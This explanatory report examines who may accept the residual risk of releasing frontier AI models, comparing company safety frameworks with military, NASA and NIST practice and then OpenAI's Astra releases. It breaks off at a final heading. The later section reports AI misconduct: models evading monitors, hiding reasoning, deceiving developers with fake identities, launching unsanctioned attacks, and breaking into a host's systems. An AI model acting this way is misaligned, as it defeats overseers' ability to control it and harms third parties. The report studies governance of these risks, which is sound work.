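# Who is authorized to accept the residual risk of deploying a frontier AI model

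## What it means to accept a residual risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test each new model for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and add safeguards before release. The safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

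The company that develops a frontier AI model usually decides whether to accept the residual risk of deploying it. It does so under rules it wrote itself in its frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding on development and deployment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Part of the problem is that people use "accepting the risk" to mean several different things.

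### What the safeguards leave over

Suppose a company has a model that can answer many questions about virology, and people send it 10,000 dangerous requests a month. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, which stops 95 percent of them and leaves 500. A classifier, a second program that reads conversations and cuts off the dangerous ones, stops 90 percent of those and leaves 50. Checks on suspicious accounts stop 80 percent of the rest, so the model still answers ten dangerous requests a month, even though the safeguards block 99.9 percent. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, which here is the risk from those ten requests.

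The numbers are invented, but developers do stack safeguards this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists the usual layers and their known weaknesses. For example, filtering dangerous material out of the training data also removes information that vaccine researchers need, and a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt.

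Multiplying the layers' failure rates together assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not. A request disguised as a veterinary question could get past both the refusal training and the classifier. If the classifier catches only half of what the refusals miss, fifty requests a month get through instead of ten. There may also be dangerous uses that nobody thought to test. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), which is identical to the international standard ISO 31073, includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. A person can accept only the risk that someone has stated, so a model may be deployed with risks that nobody has accepted.

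### Four acts that pass for one

Four acts separate those ten or fifty requests from a release: judging how large the risk is, judging whether it is tolerable, authorizing the release, and answering for the outcome.

Estimating the size of a residual risk is work for testers and threat analysts, and it requires expertise but no authority. For example, if one in 100,000 answered requests led to a serious attack, ten answered requests a month would mean roughly a 0.12 percent chance of an attack each year, and fifty a month would mean roughly 0.6 percent.

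Whether 0.12 percent is tolerable depends on the limit chosen, which tests can't determine. Both estimates would pass a limit of 1 percent a year and fail one of 0.1 percent. At 0.5 percent, the result would depend on how well the classifier works. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should in principle set this limit through a democratically legitimate process. Their model is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Without such a limit, they point out, AI developers set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

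The decision also depends on the drawbacks of reducing the risk further. A stricter classifier might cut the ten answers to five but also turn away thousands of biology students. Under the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the person responsible may stop when further reduction would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or puts more resources into reducing it. A residual risk is therefore usually one that somebody could have reduced further but chose not to.

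Authorizing a release is a further step after judging whether its risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats the two as separate stages. A company may find a risk tolerable and still hold the model back, or an executive with the power to override may release a model that fails the company's own criteria. The authorization that matters may also come before the public launch, since developers often use their newest models internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is public about how companies decide on internal use.

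The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". An executive who approves a launch date without having seen the 0.12 percent figure has therefore authorized a release but not accepted its residual risk. Acceptance in the full sense occurs when a person or body with the authority to accept a stated residual risk decides to go ahead despite it. That person or body is the acceptance authority. Some institutions combine authorization with acceptance. *Security Authorization*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, requires a senior official who authorizes a computer system to also "explicitly accept the risk" of running it, and NASA and the US military name the officials who may accept risks of a given severity.

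Whoever accepts a risk should answer for the outcome, which is why the standard definition of a risk owner includes both accountability and authority. In companies, the two can easily end up with different people. The safety lead whose name is on the risk assessment may have had no power to delay the launch, and the executive who had that power may have left by the time anything goes wrong.

### Large compared with what?

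The figures so far describe absolute risk, meaning all the risk the model poses. Many developers look instead at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already create. If a competitor's model answers the same virology questions, someone the new model refuses can use that one instead, so the new model's ten answers a month may add almost no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for the difference from any baseline, such as human performance, the technology of 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. It found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks mentioned comparison with competitors.

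One decent reason to compare risks is that catastrophes are rare, so absolute probabilities are very hard to estimate, and a difference in risk is easier to measure. Anthropic adds a reason based on incentives. Its earlier policy aimed at an acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) drops that approach on the grounds that, if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

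But a comparison with competitors also gives them part of the decision, because the least careful company helps set what all the others may accept. A developer can rarely check the comparison, since rivals keep many of their safeguards confidential. Even an accurate comparison can mislead. Williams and colleagues point out that total risk stays level only if it does not grow with the number of users, which seems unlikely for harms such as bad mental-health advice. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, a much stricter standard than matching the weakest competitor.

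Small increases in risk also add up. If each release carries 5 percent more risk than the one before, the risk doubles after fifteen releases, even though no single increase looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk can grow this way when existing models serve as the baseline. The problem gets worse if nobody knows which baseline a company is using, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found them inconsistent on this point. For models whose weights anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still treats comparison with a baseline as a useful test but concludes that a baseline taken at release cannot determine how much harm follows later.

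The choice of baseline can change who has to agree. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the board and a separate trust to approve the risk report if the company goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment.

### Signing for a fact and signing for a risk

Before the virology model is released, the head of testing might sign a statement that her team ran all 400 planned tests and that the results in the report are complete. This is an attestation, a signed statement that something is true or has been done, for which the signer is personally answerable. Anyone with the test logs can check whether it is true. The chief executive might sign a different statement, that the company will release the model despite an estimated 0.12 percent chance per year of a serious attack. This is a decision, so it can be reckless or outside the signer's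 authority, but it can't be proved false by checking a log.

US government computer security has long distinguished between vouching for a system's controls, which a reviewer does, and accepting the system's risk, which a manager does. Under one NIST definition, a manager accepts the associated risk by accrediting the system, and the accreditation must be based on a review of the system's controls.

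Many statements mix a factual finding with the acceptance of a risk. "The safeguards are adequate" sounds like a finding, but it combines an estimate of the risk, a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and a judgment that the estimate falls below that limit. An engineer who signs it has accepted a risk on the company's behalf, perhaps without noticing. One way to check such a statement is to ask what evidence would prove it false. If the answer depends on how much danger one is willing to tolerate, the person signing is accepting a risk as well as reporting facts.

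### One committee, six kinds of power

Suppose the company plans to release the model on a Tuesday. Most members of its five-person safety committee think the classifier needs another two weeks, but the chief executive wants to keep the date because a competitor launches on Thursday. Whether the release goes ahead depends much more on the committee's role than on how good its reasons are.

| The committee's role | If it objects | If it fails to meet before Tuesday | Who accepts the risk of a release |
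|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | The chief executive may release anyway | The release goes ahead | The chief executive |
| Approving | No release | No release | The committee |
| Concurring | No release | No release | The chief executive and the committee together |
| Vetoing | No release | The release goes ahead | The chief executive |
| Reviewing afterwards | The model is already public; the committee can press for changes | The release goes ahead | The chief executive |
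| Being told | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The chief executive |

An approving committee makes the decision itself and gives the sign-off, the recorded approval a release needs before it can proceed. A concurring committee can only agree to a decision someone else makes, so neither side can release the model alone. Concurrence and a veto look alike when everyone attends and votes, but they differ when a committee doesn't act. A committee that must concur can hold up a launch by not meeting. A committee with a veto has to act to stop the launch, so its veto is of little use if it hears about the launch too late.

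Advice is weaker than any of these, but it has some value because once the memo about the classifier is on file, the chief executive can no longer claim not to have known. That knowledge is part of what makes the launch an informed acceptance of the risk. The value of a later review depends on how the model was released. A company can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off if it runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

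### Dividing the work

Companies in other high-risk industries deliberately assign these roles to different people, and Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, propose that AI developers do the same. In their proposal, each risk has a risk owner, a senior manager "personally responsible" for managing it (a later version omits "personally"). Senior managers decide on releases under written go/no-go rules. A chief risk officer advises and challenges them but cannot be a risk owner, because advising on a launch and also deciding on it would be a conflict of interest. The board of directors oversees the managers. Internal auditors test whether the arrangement works, and they report to the board's audit committee so that the managers they examine cannot pressure them. A register records each risk with its owner and its level before and after safeguards.

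In terms of the six roles, the risk owners and their senior colleagues approve, the chief risk officer advises, and the auditors review. The board's role is less clear, because Campos and colleagues want it to provide "checks and balances", which could mean that it must concur, that it can veto, or that it reviews the decision the following quarter.

A second gap is that risk owners accept risks one at a time, but a company releases a whole model. If the limit for each risk were 0.5 percent a year, three owners could each accept 0.4 percent, and the company would release the model with a total risk of about 1.2 percent a year that nobody had accepted. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks commonly cover decisions on individual risks but leave the total implicit.

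Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies against this design. Ten received at least half marks for their go/no-go rules, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and SaferAI was marking against its own template. The Future of Life Institute's separate *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that several large developers sometimes still lacked "clear decision authority" after updating their frameworks.

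Four questions get behind the titles and committee names in any particular case:

- Who decides, in the sense that their yes puts the model out?
- Who can stop it, and does their silence count as consent?
- What does the decider sign: a statement of fact, an acceptance of a stated risk, or nothing?
- Who bears the harm if the decision turns out badly?

Ordinary risk management helps least with the question of who would be harmed. The ISO vocabulary deals with "risks faced by organizations", and a firm that accepts the risk of a warehouse fire stands to lose its own warehouse. NIST's definition also covers risks to individuals, other organizations and the nation, but the official who accepts those risks typically acts for a government. A chief executive who accepts the ten answered requests a month accepts a risk that falls mainly on third parties who neither built the model nor agreed to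 use it.

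## NASA and the US military: named officials accept risk by severity

Written rules in the US military and at NASA determine which official may accept which risk. Before anyone flies a new military aircraft or fires a new missile, a named official must accept the risk of each known hazard, and greater risks require more senior officials.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, explains how to rate a hazard, and the department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) names the officials who accept each level of risk. Both are still in force. The current version of the standard is the Air Force's amended text, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A working group has since found 62 gaps in it. DeLuca (2024) described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the group recommended one, but none appears to have come out. The Department of War's *DoW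 Issuances*, the renamed department's official list of rules, showed no changes to the 2020 instruction as of September 2026.

### Rating a hazard

Engineers first list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and then assign each to one of four severity categories. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard could put three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard could make someone miss a day of work, and a negligible hazard could cause only less serious harm.

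Next comes probability, on a scale from frequent to improbable. The standard prefers measured rates but allows engineers to use verbal descriptions where they have no data. In its example figures, a remote hazard has a chance of between one in a thousand and one in a million of causing an accident, and an improbable one has a chance below one in a million. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level:

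| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The program manager, who runs the project day to day, may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the acquisition executive of the service concerned, such as the Air Force, or of the whole department.

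In November 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, who accept serious risks. Each new executive would be the "single accountable official" for a portfolio (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force now has such executives for all 17 of its portfolios, including colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) dates the change to July 4, 2026 and treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process model, so the new executives presumably accept serious risks too.

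The matrix determines which official can accept a risk, but it sets no limit on how much risk the military may take. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". A program can therefore go ahead with a high risk if a senior enough official agrees. In civil aviation, by contrast, a fixed limit on catastrophic failures applies no matter who wants the aircraft to fly.

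### One hazard, two ratings

Suppose a pump in a new transport aircraft can overheat and ignite fuel vapor. The hazard is catastrophic, and engineers estimate the chance at five in a million over the life of one aircraft, which counts as remote. That combination is a serious risk in the matrix, so the program manager can't accept it and must take it to the portfolio executive.

The engineers then add a switch that cuts the power when the pump gets too hot. If the switch fails one time in ten, the chance of a fire falls to 0.5 in a million. That makes the hazard improbable and the risk medium, so the program manager can accept it. This is appropriate because a smaller danger needs less of a senior official's attention. But if the switch fails one time in four, the chance is 1.25 in a million, so the hazard is still remote and the decision stays with the executive.

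No test program could settle which of these ratings is right. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below one in a million, the engineers would need about three million aircraft lives without a fire. They have to rely on analysis instead. The lead systems engineer responsible for that analysis works for the program manager, and the engineer's rating determines whether the manager may accept the risk.

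The rules partly protect against programs lowering a risk rating for convenience. The program has to verify that each safeguard works and record the original rating, the safeguards and the acceptance in a hazard tracking system. A catastrophic hazard can't fall below medium unless the engineers eliminate it, and training, warnings and protective equipment don't count as elimination. Still, lowering a risk from serious to medium removes two outside checks. Fielding decisions have to address every serious and high risk but not every medium one, and the aircraft's users no longer have to formally agree to the risk.

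A risk's rating can also go up if accident reports or experience with similar aircraft show that the risk is higher than the engineers thought. An official, possibly a more senior one, then has to accept the revised risk. A system can need several acceptances over its life, because a flight test with one software version and the delivery of the finished aircraft expose people to different risks.

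### Who speaks for the crew

A command or agency, called the user representative, acts for the people who will fly the aircraft. When the military puts a system into service, the user representative is the body formally designated to represent the system's users. During a test, it is the command responsible for the personnel, equipment and environment exposed to the risk.

The user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, so silence blocks the acceptance. The standard also requires the representative to be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. A general who wants to keep a test date would be harder for a captain to refuse than for another general.

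For systems entering service, the 2012 text defines the user representative by reference to JCIDS, a requirements process that the department decided to abolish in August 2025. Programs must still obtain the representative's concurrence, but those following the 2012 wording have to work out which body now fills the role.

Under this arrangement, command agrees to the risk on behalf of individual pilots, who don't sign anything themselves. This is weaker than personal consent but stronger than having no say. The arrangement also separates the people who want the system delivered from the people affected by its faults.

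### The night before Challenger

NASA already had several levels of launch approval in January 1986, when a warning about the space shuttle Challenger did not reach the top levels. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle, and in 1983 it approved a waiver that let flights continue.

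On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Cold rubber seals close gaps more slowly, and the forecast for the night was well below freezing. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the recommendation. They considered the evidence about temperature inconclusive because seals had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees.

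Thiokol's team left the call to confer. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, but a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

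Thiokol's own managers overruled the engineers, though people often attribute this to NASA. A senior Marshall official had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so the company could have stopped the launch, while its engineers could only advise. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The power to stop a launch is much less effective when its holder depends on the goodwill of the people who want to launch.

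The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. Marshall's managers had treated the matter as resolved at their own level. Neither the top officials nor the crew knew what the residual risk was, so the officials authorized the launch without accepting that risk.

### Three agreements before a crew flies

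The Rogers Commission recommended creating a safety office that would report directly to NASA's administrator, and having the crew's commander or a representative take part in accepting the shuttle for flight. The separation of technical judgment from program management went further after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another seven people. The investigating board recommended an independent technical authority with control over waivers and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

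NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. They have their own chain of command up to the administrator. For a risk to human safety, three parties have to agree:

- The program, project or operations manager formally accepts the risk.
- The relevant technical authorities concur, on the technical merits of the case.
- The people who will take the risk consent to it, either themselves or through an official spokesperson, together with their supervisors.

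NASA's governance policy has stated that the "actual risk taker(s)" must "formally consent to taking the risk". The agency's current risk rules, the *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), are mandatory for its employees and run until April 19, 2027. They include a section titled "Individual Accountabilities for Risk Acceptance".

The three agreements cover different questions. The manager decides whether the mission is worth the risk, the technical authorities judge whether the analysis supports that decision, and the crew decide whether they are willing to go. An astronaut's consent doesn't make up for a bad analysis, and no one has the right to send an unwilling crew, even when the analysis is good.

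If a technical authority refuses to concur, the disagreement goes up both chains of command, and the administrator can settle it. This happened publicly in 2006, before NASA launched the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer and the head of safety declared themselves "no-go" because foam could come off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle, as it had on Columbia. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. He reasoned that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle and the program. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal, partly for the same reason, and Discovery returned safely.

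The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as twenty-four successful flights before Challenger had not proved the O-rings safe. But unlike the top officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew about his experts' objections when he made his decision in 2006. He gave reasons for going ahead and took responsibility under his own name. Independent technical authority still left him free to overrule his experts, but it ensured that he heard their objections first.

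### Signing for a computer system

In federal computer security, one official accepts the risk of a whole system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37, calls this person the authorizing official. The official receives a security plan, an assessment of the system's controls, and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs either an authorization to operate or a denial.

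Staff can prepare the documents and negotiate the fixes, but the official can't delegate the final decision or the signature. A contractor can't hold the role, even if a contractor built and runs the system. The authorization either expires on a set date or continues only while the agency monitors the system and the official keeps reviewing the risk.

When officials accept hazards one at a time, there may be nobody who accepts the total risk. Having one official accept the risk of the whole system avoids this problem, but there is no formula for adding up the risks from a weak password rule, an outdated server and a hostile intelligence service.

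### Rating an AI model this way

The military's method can be applied to the model from the previous section, which answers ten dangerous virology requests a month. A serious biological attack would be catastrophic. Its estimated chance was 0.12 percent a year if the safeguards failed independently and 0.6 percent if they didn't. On the standard's example figures, both chances count as occasional over a year of service, so experts who disagree about which is right could still agree that the risk is high and that the most senior official has to accept it.

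The period over which the risk is measured matters more than that disagreement. If the company replaces the model after six months, the lower estimate falls to 0.06 percent over the model's life. The hazard is then rated remote, the risk drops to serious, and a lower official can accept it. The successor could carry the same risk for the next six months and also go to the lower official, although the public would face the same danger over the year. To prevent this, a company that borrowed the matrix would have to rate the risk per year or across all its models.

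The severity categories also need adjusting, because the standard's top category includes both a single death and a pandemic that kills a million people. That may be reasonable for a fuel pump, but it would hide the most important difference between AI risks. The standard lets programs adapt its categories with formal approval, so a developer could add higher ones.

Estimating the probability is harder. Engineers can study how often a switch fails, but a model's failure rate also depends on attackers who look for ways around its safeguards. If someone finds a way to disguise dangerous requests and posts it online, the number the model answers could rise from ten a month to thousands within a day. Under the military's rule, an official would then have to accept the revised risk, but this would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

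The military standard offers a partial answer because it addresses a similar difficulty with ordinary software. Past failure rates are a poor guide to the chance that a particular software function will fail in a new system. Engineers therefore rate software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, from functions that only inform an operator to functions that act autonomously. Together, these ratings determine how thoroughly they must analyze and test the software. If they leave out required work on the most critical software, the military program must treat the result as a high risk and either do the work or ask the most senior official to accept the risk.

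An AI developer could adopt that last rule without estimating any probabilities. Suppose its testers planned 400 tests for a model that can act on its own and finished only 250 before the launch date. The missing 150 would count as a high risk, and the company's most senior official, rather than its safety team, would have to decide whether to accept it. The rule wouldn't measure how dangerous the model is, but the official who benefits from launching on time would see how much testing was left undone.

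A company can easily assign low risks to product managers, serious ones to vice presidents and high ones to the chief executive, but the military's chain of command is harder to copy. In the military, the user representative comes from a command that has to use the equipment, and a service's acquisition executive answers to political leaders and ultimately to Congress. Inside a company, all the officials who accept risk work for an organization that earns money from the release. The technical authority is easier to reproduce, since a company could give its safety staff a separate budget and direct access to the board. Thiokol's engineers had neither, and their vice president had to choose between their advice and the customer's wishes.

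The military and NASA also know whose consent to seek. A test exposes a particular crew, so they can ask the command responsible for that crew or the astronauts themselves. A biological attack made possible by an AI model could harm people in any country, including people who have never used the model, and the public has no comparable way to consent.

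## OpenAI: the chief executive accepts the risk

OpenAI gives one person the authority to accept residual risk. Appendix B of its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes "OpenAI Leadership" responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The same person decides whether to deploy a model, much as one official both authorizes a federal computer system and accepts its risk. Unlike that official, OpenAI's chief executive can delegate the decision.

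This is version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, and it still appears to be in force. In May 2026, in a separate document on how it meets new laws, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. No version 3 appears to have come out.

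The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. In the military, more senior officials decide on higher-rated risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or the designated person decides at both levels, and Appendix B doesn't reserve decisions on Critical models for the chief executive.

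### An advisory group that can't hold up a release

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises the chief executive. It reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers, assesses the residual risk and recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. It expects the role of chair to rotate.

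The SAG can't block a release by objecting or delay one by failing to meet. Under Appendix B, leadership can decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Its role is therefore that of an advising committee, the weakest that gives a committee a say before a launch. Only the board of directors ranks above the chief executive, and it may reverse a decision.

The SAG does have some power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The second power could matter a great deal, because a model outside the framework never reaches the formal decision about residual risk. But changes to the framework itself go through the usual process, in which the SAG makes recommendations and the person who accepts the risks decides.

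### From test results to a decision

Suppose OpenAI had built the virology model that answers ten dangerous requests a month. Its staff would first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They would send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG could then decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an evaluation by outside experts. The model would be at the High level if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

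A second document, the Safeguards Report, would then describe the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. It would also assess the residual risk and point out notable limitations in the evidence. It would include the ten answered requests and both estimates of the annual chance of a serious attack, 0.12 and 0.6 percent.

The SAG would next judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It could recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes, perhaps limiting the virology answers to verified researchers. The recommendation would go to the chief executive, who could approve or reject it.

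The framework does not quantify "sufficiently", so one member of the SAG could find 0.12 percent tolerable while another did not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, similarly objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The vague wording also affects what happens when the chief executive disagrees with the SAG. The framework requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, so a chief executive who wanted to overrule the SAG and stay within the rules would have to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient. A military official can accept a risk that the record still rates as high, so later readers can see how large a risk the official took. At OpenAI, the same choice could look like a difference of opinion about the safeguards.

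OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons for deploying the model. The list of public disclosures doesn't include the SAG's recommendation or the name of the person who decided, and Appendix B doesn't require a signature.

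### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. The reasoning is about marginal risk. The company must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it

- assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
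- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, repeats most of these conditions. They require OpenAI to remain more careful than the competitor, not just match it, so the clause alone shouldn't lead two developers to keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. The public acknowledgment would also give outsiders a chance to object.

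But "more protective" could mean several things. Suppose a competitor's model answers one in 100 dangerous virology requests and OpenAI's answers one in 1,000. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to one in 200 and still be twice as protective per request. If OpenAI received 100,000 such requests a month and the competitor 10,000, OpenAI's model would give 500 dangerous answers a month instead of 100, while the competitor's would give 100. Whether this raised the overall risk would depend on how many of those users would otherwise have gone to the competitor. OpenAI would estimate that number itself, and the decision would then go to the chief executive like any other.

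Competitors' models can also affect a decision without any public acknowledgment. In every ordinary assessment of safeguards, the SAG considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. The SAG could therefore conclude, partly from this comparison, that existing safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI wouldn't have to invoke the special clause.

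### Astra becomes the first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

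Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI then paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model needs, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

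OpenAI published the Critical standard and the finding that Astra met it in the same post, although it had expected to add the standard to its framework first. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had specified the safeguards during August and so did not need to stop all development. A stricter reader would answer that the standard should have been in the framework before anyone judged Astra against it.

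OpenAI published a good deal of evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring as further layers of protection beyond the model's refusals. In another test, researchers gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

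OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Whoever approved the release could therefore have known about this risk and accepted it in the full sense.

Under Appendix B, either Altman or a person he had designated must have given approval. OpenAI's two September posts use "we" throughout, and neither identifies that person or describes what the SAG recommended.

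The evidence soon changed. On September 9, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed safety report, to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it had used fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

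In the military, findings like these could require an official to accept the revised risk. OpenAI's framework commits the company to review its safeguards when there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but it doesn't explicitly require the chief executive to accept the risk again.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of the institute's report, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Security concerns from the company's own researchers led to the delay, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good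 call*, adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or canceled it. The Associated Press reported a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release it. Both descriptions fit Jackson's account, in which OpenAI dropped the planned October release but intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

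None of these reports names the person who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but she may have made it herself, recommended it to Altman, or only announced it. It is also unclear whether the SAG took part. The framework could well have applied, because it covers the danger of a model that is very good at hacking and tends to exceed its instructions.

The GPT-6.1 case is limited evidence about who has the authority to accept risk, because many people can stop a release before it reaches the chief executive. Researchers can object, or a safety team can decline to put the model forward, and if that stops the release, nobody has to accept any risk. Someone needs that authority only when a model is released, so GPT-6 Astra is the better test of Appendix B. GPT-6.1 does show that objections from OpenAI's staff can influence a release decision even when the launch is only weeks away.

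OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is unclear what the company changed in the meantime. The most useful evidence would be both versions' results on the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and the score OpenAI considers good enough. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the score it requires.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

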